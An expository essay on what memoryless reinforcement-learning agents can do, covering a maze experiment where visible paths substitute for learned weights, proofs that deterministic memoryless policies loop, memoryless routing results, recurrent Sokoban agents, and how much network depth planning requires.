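Martin and colleagues tested whether a learner that could see a path did at least as well as a larger learner that couldn't. The agents moved through a 13×13 grid in search of a fixed goal they couldn't see. Each time they reached it, they earned a reward of 1 and went back to the start. Each square had its own faint pattern of 8×8 black and white pixels, and the agent saw the 3×3 block of squares around it. In some conditions, the agent's view also showed a path. Martin and colleagues trained linear Q-learners, which score each action with a weighted sum of pixels, and Q-learners that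 used small neural networks. Neither kind kept any memory between steps. They ran every condition 30 times with different random starting weights.

The linear learners' average total reward, which equals the number of times they reached the goal, was as follows.

| Weights per action | 16 | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path visible | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
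| Misleading path visible | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| Agent's own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

A learner that had 16 weights per action and could see the shortest path reached the goal more than three times as often as a learner that had 64 weights per action and saw no path. Martin and colleagues conclude that the environment supplied memory equivalent to up to 48 weights per action.

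In these experiments, "capacity" means the number of learned weights, which hold what an agent has learned over thousands of episodes. It does not measure working memory, which holds what has happened in the current episode. The number of weights also determined how much of its view the linear learner could see, from the central 4×4 pixels with 16 weights to all 24×24 with 576. The experimenters drew the shortest path themselves, so it guided the learner as a signpost would and did not record anything the learner had done.

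Results with other drawings support this reading. A path that started toward the goal and then veered off helped the largest learner as much as the shortest path did. Random paths and geometric landmarks also improved some results. Martin and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents did more than follow paths. A simpler explanation is that any distinctive drawing makes the squares easier to tell apart, even if it records nothing about the past.

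Only one test let the agent produce the record. As the agent moved, a thin, noisy trail appeared behind it and gradually faded. Agents with a trail had a higher average than agents without one at all five sizes. The 256-weight learner with a trail did significantly better than the 400-weight learner without one, but that 400-weight learner did worse than the 256-weight learner without a trail. The two 256-weight learners differed by only about 1.4 standard errors.

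Martin and colleagues also report weaker evidence, at the 0.11 level, that the trail helps a learner with 400 weights. The only larger learner had 576 weights and averaged 7,784 without a trail, slightly more than the 400-weight learner's 7,639 with one. It is unclear which comparison the 0.11 refers to, and the averages don't support the claim that the trail helps as much as extra weights at that size.

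Whether the trail served as working memory depends on how long it lasted. At every step, the environment picked 300 of the picture's 104 × 104 pixels at random and erased any trail there with probability 0.25. About half of a trail's pixels remained after 100 steps. Crossing an open 13×13 grid from corner to corner takes 24 moves, so a trail could outlast several successful episodes, and Martin and colleagues don't state whether the environment cleared it between them. If it did, the trail showed the agent where it had already been in the current episode, which is working memory. Otherwise, the agent may have followed its own earlier routes to the goal, as ants follow a scent trail to food.

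### Whose memory is it?

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether storage of this kind can belong to the agent. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in *The Extended Mind* (1998) that it can. They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to know in a notebook. To visit a museum, he looks up the address, while another visitor, Inga, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers held that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed that the museum was at that address even before he looked. Their conditions were that Otto always has the notebook with him, can get the information easily, trusts it without checking, and wrote it down because he had accepted it earlier.

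A trail on the floor meets some of these conditions. A policy that reacts directly to what it observes uses the trail without checking it, but only an agent that sees the whole maze always has the trail available. The shortest path in Martin and colleagues' experiments fails the last condition, because the agent had no part in drawing it.

Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa replied in *The Bounds of Cognition* (2001) that a mind can rely on an object without the object becoming part of it. Words in a notebook have meaning only because people have agreed on it, but thoughts, they argued, must have some meaning that doesn't depend on such agreements. They also pointed out that human memory has regularities that notebooks lack, such as better recall for the first and last items in a list. The disagreement depends on whether memory is defined by what it does or by how it works. If it is defined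 by what it does, marks on a maze floor can count as memory even though they don't share the recall patterns of human memory.

Martin and colleagues judge whether their agents' paths count as external memory using three criteria, which Sims and Kiverstein took from the philosopher Kourken Michaelian and applied to slime mould trails. External memory must improve the agent's decisions, it must be changeable, and some process must select which stored information is relevant. Martin and colleagues argue that the paths improve decisions because the agents earn more reward, that the fading trail is changeable, and that learning selects the relevant information by gradually steering the agents toward useful squares.

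The drawn paths never change, so they fail the second criterion. Martin and colleagues respond that the criteria may need refining, since the fixed paths still produced the effect. But the same result could mean the effect isn't memory. Their case for selection is also weak, because learning shapes a policy over many episodes, while a person searching their memory picks out one item at a particular moment.

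An experimenter could wipe the floor halfway through an episode to find out where the information is stored, though this wouldn't settle whose information it is. A mouse that relied on marks would lose the information stored in them, while one with memory inside its network would carry on as before.

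## Where do memoryless local steps fail to reach the target?

If a mouse has a memoryless policy and leaves no marks, it cannot tell whether it has visited a square before. When it returns to one, it faces the same situation as last time, and a deterministic policy makes the same move again. One wrong turn can therefore trap the mouse in a loop and lose the whole episode.

### A repeated state repeats forever

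Suppose that the agent observes the whole state, that its policy is deterministic and stays the same throughout the episode, and that the environment is deterministic too. The next state then depends only on the current one. With G(s) as shorthand for F(s, π(s)),

s(t+1) = G(s(t)).

Suppose a run is in the same state at two steps i and j, with i < j. Since s(i) = s(j), applying G k times to both gives s(i+k) = s(j+k) for every k, so from step i on, the run repeats the states s(i) to s(j−1). If it hasn't reached the target by step j, it never will. A successful run therefore never visits a state twice, and in an environment with S states it takes at most S − 1 steps.

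The proof needs all of its conditions. Van Zuijlen and Antunes let the policy depend on the step number t, so it could go left from a square at step 10 and right from the same square at step 20. Random slips can knock an agent out of a cycle. If the mouse marks the floor, a newly marked square is a new state, even if the mouse has stood there before.

### Wrong turns in a tree maze

If the walls are fixed and only the mouse moves, the state is the mouse's position. In a tree maze, exactly one path joins the start to the target without visiting any square twice. A successful run of a deterministic memoryless policy never visits a square twice, so it must follow that path, which is the shortest route. The mouse never explores a dead end and then finds its way out.

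In a small example, a corridor leads to a junction J, with the cheese two squares to the right and a dead end two squares to the left. The policy mistakenly turns left at J and arrives at square L. If it goes left at L, it reaches the dead end, has to return to L, and goes left again. If it goes right at L, it returns to J and goes left again. Either way, it moves between the same two squares until the episode ends.

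A memoryless mouse that fails in a tree maze ends up either stuck on one square, where it stands still or pushes against a wall, or stepping back and forth between two neighbouring squares. It can't cycle through three or more squares because a tree maze has no loops. The mouse can get stuck in a corridor as well as at a junction. A person in a corridor keeps walking in the same direction, but a memoryless mouse doesn't know which end it came from, so it has to work out the direction again on every square. If the directions it picks on two adjacent squares point toward each other, that is enough to trap it.

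A wrong move at one square also makes the policy fail from every start whose route crosses that square. The squares from which the policy succeeds form a single connected region around the target, and a mistake next to the target can cut off most of the maze. If a route passes 20 junctions and the policy independently has a 0.95 probability of moving correctly at each, it succeeds about 36 percent of the time.

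More time would not help a deterministic mouse. The longest possible successful run in a maze of 337 squares takes 336 moves, and the environment variant described earlier allows 500. A deterministic mouse that reaches that limit has been in a cycle since step 337 at the latest.

All this assumes that nothing else in the image changes. If the picture of the mouse also showed which of four directions it last moved in, the state would be its position and that direction, and the mouse could pass each square up to four times. The direction also shows which exit the mouse arrived by, which is all that the exit-by-exit tour of a tree requires. A memoryless policy that saw the direction could therefore cover the whole maze without working out where the cheese is. The tour takes up to 672 moves, so it might exceed a 500-step limit, but the mouse could back out of wrong branches.

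### Choosing actions at random

If the mouse samples its actions from the network's probabilities instead of always taking the most likely one, it can revisit a square and still reach the target, because it may leave in a different direction the second time.

The extreme case is a random walk, which ignores the target and picks any open direction with equal probability, yet eventually reaches every connected square. *Random Walks, Universal Traversal Sequences, and the Complexity of Maze Problems* (Aleliunas, Karp and colleagues, 1979) studies how long this takes. Karloff, Paturi and Simon (1988) state its result for connected networks of n places, each with d numbered exits. A random list of exit numbers, with a length of the order of d²n³ log n, very probably leads through every place in every such network, from any start. Following the list takes no observation, but it does take memory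 to keep one's place, whereas drawing a new number at each step needs no memory.

Random walks are slow, though. Take a straight corridor that is closed at one end, with the target 60 squares from that end. The walker starts at the closed end, and on every later square it moves forward or back with equal probability. Let e(i) be the average number of steps it needs to get from square i to square i+1 for the first time. At the closed end it can only go forward, so e(0) = 1. On any other square it spends one step, and half the time that step takes it back to square i−1, so that it has to return and try again:

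e(i) = 1 + ½(e(i−1) + e(i)), and therefore e(i) = e(i−1) + 2.

A random walk starting at the closed end of a corridor takes 1 step to reach the next square, then on average 3 more to reach the one after that, then 5, and so on, so it needs an average of 60² = 3,600 steps to cover 60 squares. The walker that aimed for the end of its corridor and slipped back one time in ten needed about 75 steps for the same distance. The random walk has only about a 1.5 percent chance of covering the 60 squares within 500 steps. A walker that chose uniformly among the maze network's five actions would also waste steps on walls and on standing still, which raises its average to 9,150 steps.

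A trained policy usually falls between these extremes. Suppose it moves forward with probability p and back with probability q = 1 − p. The same reasoning gives

e(i) = (1 + q·e(i−1)) / p.

If the policy steps toward the target with probability p = 0.9 throughout a long corridor, each square after the first few takes about 1.25 steps on average. A single square where p = 0.1 adds 22.5 steps on average, two in a row add 245, and three add about 2,270. A deterministic policy that always took the most likely action would never get past even one such square. Choosing actions at random therefore limits an isolated mistake to a short delay, but a few mistakes in a row can still use up the whole episode.

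### Rules that see only their surroundings

The maze network has a map of the whole layout. Computer scientists who study message routing ask what a memoryless rule can do without one. In their problem, a message has to travel along the links of a network drawn on a plane to reach a target. At each place, the rule uses only the coordinates of that place, its neighbours and the target.

*Memoryless Routing in Convex Subdivisions* (Chen, Devroye and colleagues, 2018) reports that one deterministic memoryless rule, Greedy-Compass, finds the target in every triangulation, a network whose links divide the plane into triangles. The rule fails on some convex subdivisions, in which the regions can be any convex polygons. Bose and Morin found 17 convex subdivisions, with 17 places each, such that every deterministic memoryless rule fails on at least one of them. These 17 networks are the same for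 every rule, whereas in Budach's theorem about automata in mazes the trap depends on the automaton.

The impossibility arises because the message cannot revisit a place, so one random bit per step removes it. At each place, a rule called Random-Compass finds the neighbours closest to the target's direction on the clockwise and counterclockwise sides, then tosses a coin to choose between them. In a convex subdivision, some sequence of tosses always leads to the target, so the message eventually arrives.

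Random-Compass can be far slower than a plain random walk, even though it uses the direction of the target. Chen and colleagues constructed a triangulation with four paths of k places leading inward to the target. At each place on a path, a coin toss moves the message either one place closer or back to the outer edge. The message therefore needs k favorable tosses in a row, which takes 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 2 tosses on average. With k = 20, the network has 81 places, no two of them more than three links apart, and Random-Compass takes about 2.1 million steps on average from the edge. A plain random walk between two places takes, on average, at most twice the number of links times the distance between them. A triangulation of 81 places has at most 237 links, so the walk takes at most 2 × 237 × 3 = 1,422 steps on average.

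Chen and colleagues proved that no random memoryless rule can beat the random walk by more than a constant factor in the worst case. For every such rule, there is a convex subdivision of about n places on which the rule takes on the order of n² steps, and a random walk never takes more than that order.

The proof begins with a path of L links. Whatever probabilities a memoryless rule uses at each place on the path, the average time to go from one end to the other and back is at least 2L². A rule that favors moving right makes the trip right faster but the return slower. The bound holds because the odds against moving right and the odds against moving left at any place are reciprocals, and a positive number and its reciprocal add up to at least 2.

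If the rule starts in the middle of a path, L links from each end, it has only two neighbours, and nothing it can observe indicates which end leads to the target. For at least one of the ends, it needs an average of at least (2/3)L² steps to get there, or 2,400 steps when L = 60. Chen and colleagues then join such paths into a network in which the target lies beyond the slow end. An agent with one bit of memory to store its current direction would walk to one end, turn around and reach the other in at most 180 moves.

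Giving a memoryless rule information about more of the graph doesn't remove the limit either. van Renssen and Sakaguchi (2025) studied ordered theta-graphs, which are built one point at a time. The plane around each new point is divided into k equal wedges, and the point is linked to the nearest earlier point in each wedge. They proved that for any fixed h, no deterministic memoryless rule can find every target in these graphs, even with information about everything within h links of the current point.

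The proof uses two networks in which the rule must make the same choice at the start. For h = 5, each network is a single chain of 13 places. The start has five places on each side, and beyond them the chain continues to one more place and then the target, on the left in one network and on the right in the other. The target has the same coordinates in both, straight below the start, so its position doesn't show which way to go. From the start, the rule can use only the part of the network within five links, which is identical in both, so it must choose the same direction. In one network, that direction leads to a dead end. Reaching the target would then mean passing the start again, where the rule would make the same choice. A rule that used more distant links could distinguish these two chains, but it would fail on one of a similar pair of longer chains.

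The same networks become easy with a little memory. In van Renssen and Sakaguchi's method, the message first moves to places with lower and lower insertion numbers until it reaches the first place that was added. From there it searches a tree that covers the whole network, going down each branch and back. It carries only the locations of the first and previous places and one bit that records whether it last went outward or back. The geometry of the network shows the route back from any place, so the message doesn't need a list of the places it has passed through. The number of moves grows in proportion to n.

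This method counts as using constant memory because it stores a fixed number of items, but each item has to identify one of n places, which takes about log₂ n bits. Its route can also be arbitrarily many times longer than the shortest one.

### Squares that look alike

Routing rules at least use the current coordinates. An agent that sees only the openings around it may be unable to tell two squares apart, even when they require different moves. Peshkin and colleagues' cart had this problem in the middle of its track.

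An agent on a row of five squares has to reach square 3, starting from square 1 or square 5 with equal probability. It recognises the two ends, but squares 2 and 4 look the same to it. If its policy is to go right on those two squares, it reaches the target from square 1 in two moves, but from square 5 it moves back and forth between squares 4 and 5 forever. If its policy is to go left, it succeeds from square 5 and fails from square 1. Every deterministic memoryless policy therefore fails from at least one side.

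Suppose instead that on these squares the agent goes right with probability p. From square 1, each attempt takes two moves and succeeds with probability p, so the average is 2/p moves. From square 5 it is 2/(1−p). Over both starts, the average is

1/p + 1/(1−p),

which is smallest at p = ½, where it equals 4. An agent that could see the whole row would need two moves, and so would one that remembered which end it had left.

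Satinder Singh, Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan showed in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (1994) that under partial observation, the best random memoryless policy can outperform the best deterministic one by an arbitrarily large margin. It can also fall arbitrarily far short of what an agent with full observation achieves. Michael Littman proved in *Memoryless Policies: Theoretical Limitations and Practical Results* (1994) that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy under partial observation is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

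### Cycles in a recurrent Sokoban agent

For a network with internal memory, returning to an earlier position can be useful, as in Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto target squares. The agent can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable. It sees the whole board and loses a little reward on every move.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network whose three recurrent layers run three times per move, giving nine layers of computation in sequence. The network carries its internal state over to the next move. On levels of medium difficulty, the agent often walked in a cycle, returning to an earlier position without touching a box. The researchers counted 13,702 such cycles, most of which began in the first five steps. They trained a simple classifier to read the planned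 box moves from the network's activity and scored those plans against the moves it later made. On hard levels, plans scored 51 percent at the start of a cycle and 68 percent at matching moments outside cycles, but they improved by 0.96 points per step during cycles, compared with 0.60 outside. Making the network process the first image for six extra steps before it could move removed about 75 percent of the early cycles and raised the share of levels solved by 4.7 percentage points. In a retrained version that received a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, standing still replaced many of the cycles, while the total number of steps spent cycling or standing still stayed about the same.

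These results support the view that cycles give the network time to compute, though not all cycles do. Some brought no more improvement than ordinary steps, and about a quarter of the early cycles remained after the six extra steps. The network also doesn't seem to represent clearly whether it is in a cycle, since a classifier trained to detect this from its activity did only modestly better than one that always answered yes.

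The cycles don't contradict the proof about repeated states. When the board returns to an earlier state, the network's internal state has changed, so the state of the whole system is new. A deterministic memoryless network would receive the same image, repeat the same calculation and go around the cycle until the episode ended, after 120 steps in these tests. A memoryless network that drew its actions at random could leave the cycle, but its next decision would be based on no more information than before.

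Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a feedforward network on the same game. It had 3.07 million parameters, compared with the recurrent network's 1.29 million, but it solved 59.4 percent of medium levels while the recurrent network solved 76.6 percent. A classifier could read long plans from its activity too, but these plans were no better later in an episode than at the start, because the network computed them anew from each image. Within a single pass, the plans improved from the early layers to the middle ones.

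Later work shows that the information the recurrent network carries from step to step is largely its plan. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, decoded similar plans from a separately trained agent of the same type. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, identified 59 channels in the network's internal state that hold future moves of the boxes or the agent. When they erased what these channels had carried over from earlier steps, so that the network had to recompute them from the latest image, the solve rate dropped by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen plan channels lowered it by 41.3 percent, so the number of channels erased doesn't fully explain the difference.

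The feedforward and recurrent networks in the 2024 comparison differed in more than memory. Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, ran a more closely matched test, also on Sokoban. They trained agents with nearly the same architecture and roughly the same computation per move, but only some carried their internal state from one move to the next. Those agents scored best with two to four layers. The others scored worse at every budget, and with the largest budget they were still improving with depth at 16 layers.

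Anokhin and colleagues then compared the plans of a two-layer and a four-layer agent that both carried their state over. The two-layer agent's plans were less complete at first but caught up within a few moves, and the two agents scored almost the same. A memoryless agent can't catch up this way. In Sokoban, its pushes change the next board it receives, but it has only a single pass to compute any part of the plan that isn't visible on the board.

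## When does the depth of a single decision still matter?

How much computation a memoryless agent needs to choose its next move depends on the required lookahead, which is how far beyond the agent's position the policy must take the layout of walls and openings into account to choose correctly. If the policy also receives the target's coordinates, they give it the target's direction at any distance, but not whether a wall stands in between.

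Kim, He and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, give a formula for lookahead. They trained transformers to name the next place on a path through a graph, which is a set of places joined by links. In their graphs every link runs one way, and no series of links leads back to where it began. If P is the path to the target and S₁, S₂ and so on are the paths that leave the current place in other directions, the lookahead is

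L = min(|P|, maxᵢ |Sᵢ|),

where the bars stand for the number of steps in a path.

The formula takes a minimum because a network can find the right exit in two ways. It can trace back from the target one step per round, which takes |P| rounds. Or it can rule out the wrong exits by closing, in each round, every place except the target that has no open link leading out. Each dead end then shrinks by one step per round, so the number of rounds needed equals the length of the longest wrong branch. If the target is 60 steps away and every wrong branch ends within three, three rounds are enough at every place along the way. When Kim and colleagues generated random graphs without special care, the lookahead was typically 1 or 2 and larger values were exponentially rarer, so they had to design graphs specifically to make it larger.

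In a maze the agent can also turn back, so the path it came by counts as a wrong direction, and that path gets longer with every move.

The separate moves also have to add up to an arrival. They do if some quantity falls with every move. Let V(s) be a whole number that is 0 only at the target. If

V(F(s, π(s))) ≤ V(s) − 1

at every other state the agent passes through, it arrives within V(s(0)) moves. The network doesn't have to compute V, only to choose a move that lowers it. Acting can replace depth wherever a shallow network can make that choice.

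*On the Size of Reactive Plans* (Jonsson and Bäckström, 1996) gives an example of what can happen when no quantity is guaranteed to fall with each action. In everyday terms, an agent has to open a door in a room with a lamp. When the lamp is on, the agent's planner returns "switch the lamp off, then open the door". When the lamp is off, it returns "switch the lamp on, then open the door". Either plan would work, but an agent that carries out only the first action and then replans will switch the lamp on and off forever. If the planner always returned a shortest plan, the number of remaining actions would fall by one each time, and the agent would open the door.

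### An open room, a corridor and a junction

In a room without walls, the agent needs no lookahead. It can move right if the target is further right, left if it is further left, and otherwise up or down, and every such move brings it one square closer. A fully connected layer can find the horizontal direction by weighting each position by its column number, adding the weight where the target is and subtracting it where the agent is. The sign of the result gives the direction. In a 25×25 room the target is at most 48 moves away, and in a 1,000×1,000 room at most 1,998. Both rooms need the same number of layers, although adding the terms of the sum in pairs takes about 20 rounds in the larger room instead of about 10.

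In a straight corridor, an agent needs only one bit of information, whether the target is to the left or the right. A winding corridor is harder because it may run left for ten squares to end up further right, so the agent needs to know which way along the corridor leads to the target. If it enters at one end and can see its own heading, it only has to avoid turning back. That rule uses only the adjacent squares and works equally well for 60 squares and 60,000.

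An agent in the middle of a winding 60-square corridor has 30 squares on either side. If only the ends show which way is right, an agent without a heading needs a lookahead of 30, so a single bit that stores the heading can save up to 30 layers of tracing. Message routing has the same trade-off. In *Bounding the locality of distributed routing algorithms*, Bose, Carmi and Durocher studied rules that use the layout of the network within k links of the message's current place. Some of the rules also use where the message started or which neighbour last passed it on. The paper proves tight bounds on k for the different combinations.

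Now suppose a junction J has two branches of 40 squares that approach the cheese from opposite sides, and a wall fills the 40th square of one branch. A second maze is identical except that the wall fills the 40th square of the other branch. A deterministic memoryless policy with a lookahead of 39 picks the same exit at J in both mazes, so it fails in one of them, as in van Renssen and Sakaguchi's two chains.

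Walking into the branch gives the agent a better view, but it can still get stuck. Suppose its lookahead is 30. From square 10 of the left branch, it can see that square 40 is a wall, so it turns back. From square 9, the wall is 31 squares away and out of view. The agent is in the same situation as on its way in, so it steps to square 10 again and goes back and forth until the episode ends. A lookahead of 40 at J would have avoided this. An agent that could see its heading would need a lookahead of only one square. At worst, it would walk 39 squares into the wrong branch and 39 back, then take the other exit.

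### Reaching further than one square per layer

Breadth-first search covers one square per layer, so this junction seems to need 40 layers. But that is how far one algorithm reaches, and other algorithms reach further. Path doubling, the method described earlier that keeps a table of all pairs of squares, follows the rule

R₂ₖ(i, j) = OR over all m of (Rₖ(i, m) AND Rₖ(m, j)),

where Rₖ(i, j) is true if a path of at most k moves joins squares i and j. A route through n squares has at most n − 1 moves, so about log₂ n rounds cover every pair. For the 337 open squares of the maze, that is nine rounds and 337² = 113,569 entries. To choose an exit, the network leaves the agent's own square out of the maze and checks which of its neighbours still has a path to the target.

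Doubling saves less when we count serial depth in elementary operations instead of layers. A doubling round takes one AND and then an OR over up to 337 middle squares, for a serial depth of 1 + 9 = 10. Six rounds, enough for 64 moves, have a depth of 60. A round of breadth-first search combines five marks and checks that the square is open, which has a depth of four, so 40 rounds have a depth of 160. Doubling cuts the number of rounds by a factor of almost seven, but it cuts the serial depth by a factor of less than three.

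In a transformer, every position can read from every other position within a single layer, so the receptive field sets no limit. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) calculated exactly how far a simplified transformer can reach. Each layer multiplies three copies of what the model has computed so far, which joins three stretches of path end to end and triples the reach. With L layers, the model can correctly decide which places are connected in every graph where connected places are at most 3ᴸ steps apart. For any choice of non-negative weights, it fails on some graph with a distance of 3ᴸ + 1.

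Four layers therefore reach 81 steps, more than twice what the junction needs. But each added layer makes the network store more numbers per square. With four layers and 337 squares, it ends up with about 3.6 million numbers, roughly 111 times the 32,768 in the layer halfway through the maze network.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) shows that a transformer with k ≥ 3 layers can look 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps ahead, so a lookahead of 40 takes nine layers. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) constructs a transformer that repeats the same layers about log₂ n times and uses n³ padding tokens, which are blank inputs that serve only as workspace. For 337 squares, this construction needs about 38 million padding tokens and, by the paper's formula, 37 layers.

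Tree mazes, which have no loops, don't need the table of pairs. *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?* (Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues, 2023) points out that always taking the rightmost turn links the moves in such a maze into a single chain. In the 337-square maze, this chain has 672 moves, because it uses each of the 336 links between neighbouring squares once in each direction. Suppose each move stores a pointer to the next move in the chain. In each round, every move replaces its pointer with the one stored at the move it points to. This doubles the reach, so ten rounds cover all 672 moves. If the moves also add up how many moves they skip and stop at the target, each exit from the agent's square ends up with the number of moves the chain takes from there to the target. The correct exit has the smallest number, because a chain that starts into a wrong branch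 has to come back and take the correct exit later.

This method needs only ten rounds and 672 pointers, so neither the maze network's depth of 15 layers nor its width rules it out. The obstacle is that in each round, an entry has to read from wherever its pointer leads. An attention layer can do this, but a convolutional layer reads only from nearby positions.

About log₂ n layers are provably enough, but whether a fixed number could be enough for graphs of any size is an open question. Most researchers think not. Ye and colleagues recount that standard transformers of fixed depth can compute only functions in the class TC⁰, described earlier. TC⁰ lies inside NC¹, the class of circuits with two-input gates and a depth that grows like log n. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* notes that NC¹ circuits cannot solve connectivity in directed graphs unless NC¹ equals NL, the class of problems that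 a nondeterministic machine can solve with logarithmic memory. Nobody has proved that the two classes differ. The 3ᴸ limit has been proved only for the simplified transformer with non-negative weights.

### Do networks learn to look ahead?

Kim and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on graphs of up to 41 places with lookaheads spread evenly up to 20, and the networks became nearly perfect. The researchers traced which positions exchanged information and found a form of path doubling. For each place, the network held the set of places reachable from it, and each layer merged these sets. A network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 also handled 13 and 14, but nothing longer. It often merged smaller sets than it could have, which was enough for the graphs it was trained on.

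With eight layers, the share of training runs that succeeded fell to almost zero as the graphs grew, and larger networks did not learn the task more reliably.

Ye and colleagues found that training on examples beyond a network's reach can make it worse on examples within its reach. They trained two-layer transformers on random graphs of 20 places, and the networks were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. But the networks almost always failed on two separate chains of ten places, even though no path there is longer than nine steps, the limit for two layers (3²). They had learned to guess from the number of links at each place instead of tracing paths. According to the theory, training graphs within a network's reach favour path tracing, while graphs beyond it favour guessing. When Ye and colleagues trained only on graphs within reach, the networks learned to trace paths. If the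 same holds for policies, a maze-solving network trained mostly on layouts too deep for it could learn cues that also mislead it in easy layouts.

A network that can write down where it has been needs much less depth. Ma and Sojoudi prove that two layers are enough for depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end, backs up and tries the next. The network's input contains the list of links and the places visited so far. The first layer attaches each link's starting place to its end, and the second finds a link from the current place to an unvisited one. A single layer can't do this on dense graphs unless its size grows with the square of the number of places. Kim and colleagues found that three layers could learn to continue a written depth-first search at every graph size they tested, although training became harder as the graphs grew. Extra depth lets such a network avoid some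 dead ends that it would otherwise enter and back out of.

### Planning problems sorted by depth and breadth

Mao and colleagues asked how large a feedforward policy has to be for planning problems in general. Their policies take the current state and a goal and return an action. The state is a list of facts about objects, such as "block A is on block B", and each action requires certain conditions to hold first and changes certain facts. The networks are relational, meaning they apply the same weights to any number of objects. Depth is the number of layers, and breadth is the largest number of objects that a single feature can relate.

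The analysis starts from serialized goal regression search, which works backwards from the goal. It finds an action that would achieve the goal, lists that action's preconditions and achieves them in a fixed order, applying the same procedure to each. Suppose the goal is to clear block B, which has block A on top. The last action is to lift A off B. Before that, the robot has to clear A and then free its hand. If block C is on A, the robot has to lift C off first, and so on up the tower.

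A problem's width is the number of achieved conditions that the search must protect while it works on the next one. In Blocks World, the standard block-stacking problem, the width is 1. For example, after lifting C off A, the robot must free its hand without putting C back on A. Mao and colleagues proved that if the width is k and there are N possible facts, the search takes time at most proportional to Nᵏ⁺¹, subject to conditions on how the subgoals fit together. A relational network can carry out the search with a breadth that depends only on k and the type of facts, but its depth grows with the length of the plan.

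The depth can be much smaller if a simple test of the current state shows which rule to apply next. The network then only has to descend through the nested subgoals to the one the agent should work on now. If every rule leaves b subgoals to solve in turn, a plan of T actions is about log_b T levels deep. The Towers of Hanoi fits this pattern, although Mao and colleagues don't analyse it. Moving 20 disks means moving 19, then the largest, then 19 again, so b = 2 and the million-move plan is 20 levels deep. In Blocks World, clearing a block leaves one nested subgoal at each level, so the depth equals the number of blocks above it.

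Mao and colleagues sort problems into three classes by what the network needs as the number of objects grows:

- **Constant depth and constant breadth.** In Gripper, a robot carries objects between rooms and can go directly from any room to any other, so it never has to find a path.
- **Growing depth and constant breadth.** In Logistics, vehicles deliver packages through a network of places, and the depth grows with the length of the route. Blocks World is also in this class.
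- **Growing depth and growing breadth.** In Sokoban, several boxes may block the way, and no simple rule gives the order in which to move them.

They then trained networks on small problems with about ten objects and tested them on larger ones. In the Assembly3 task, the agent picks an object of type A, then a matching object of type B, then an object of type C that matches the B. The right first choice depends on matches two links away, however many objects there are.

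| Task and measure | Layers | 10 objects | 30 objects | 50 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly3, success rate | 1 | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| Assembly3, success rate | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Logistics, success rate | 3 | 100% | 30% | 23% |
| Logistics, success rate | n/5 + 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Blocks World, average plan length | 3 | 2.9 | 10.2 | 15.7 |
| Blocks World, average plan length | n/10 + 3 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.5 |

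Both Blocks World networks succeeded every time. A shallow policy can keep moving clear blocks to the table, adding one with each move, until the right block is clear. Here acting replaces depth, but with 50 blocks the plan is more than four times as long. In Logistics the links between places mostly run one way, so a truck that takes a wrong turn usually can't come back.

Mao and colleagues construct networks of growing depth, but they don't prove that shallower ones are impossible. Path doubling shows that greater breadth can replace depth for path-finding. Its rule relates three squares at once (the two ends and the middle), whereas the Logistics networks had a breadth of 2.

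### General policies

Blai Bonet, Hector Geffner and Simon Ståhlberg have studied the same question using logic. A general policy solves every problem in a domain, whatever the number of objects. *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains* (2024) traces the idea of writing such policies as short rules to work by Bonet and Geffner from 2018. To clear a block, for example, a policy can use two features, the number n of blocks above it and whether the hand is full. If the hand is empty and n is above 0, the policy picks up the top block. If the hand is full, it puts the block down elsewhere. Every pickup lowers n by one and nothing raises it, so the policy always finishes.

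A graph neural network, in which each object repeatedly updates its features from those of related objects, can represent only what can be expressed in C₂, a logic that allows counting but only two variables in a formula. *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2021) confirmed this in experiments. The networks learned policies that were optimal at any problem size when C₂ features were enough to define the distance to the goal, and failed when the problem needed three variables.

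In *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* (2022), the same three researchers got around the limit by adding facts to the state. If the input states directly that block A is somewhere above block B, the network doesn't have to follow the tower from block to block, because the program that prepares the input has already done that deep part of the computation. Mao and colleagues suggest the same remedy for Blocks World.

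Ståhlberg and colleagues also found that methods for learning optimal policies don't always produce policies that generalise, because in some domains it is easy to find a plan but NP-hard to find a shortest one. So the depth a decision needs also depends on how good the decision has to be. More recent work raises the networks' expressive power by computing features for groups of objects instead of single objects, which increases the breadth. Symbolic research also continues, for instance in *Learning General Policies From Examples* (2025).

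### How much can a policy store in advance?

A network that can't compute a decision in one pass may still get it right if training has already done the computation. Over many episodes, training adjusts the weights to make moves that led to reward more likely. The weights come to hold a compressed result of all those trials, which the network can use in a single pass. Researchers call this amortised optimisation. Direct optimisation instead compares candidate actions or plans at the moment of decision, as when an agent runs breadth-first search before every move.

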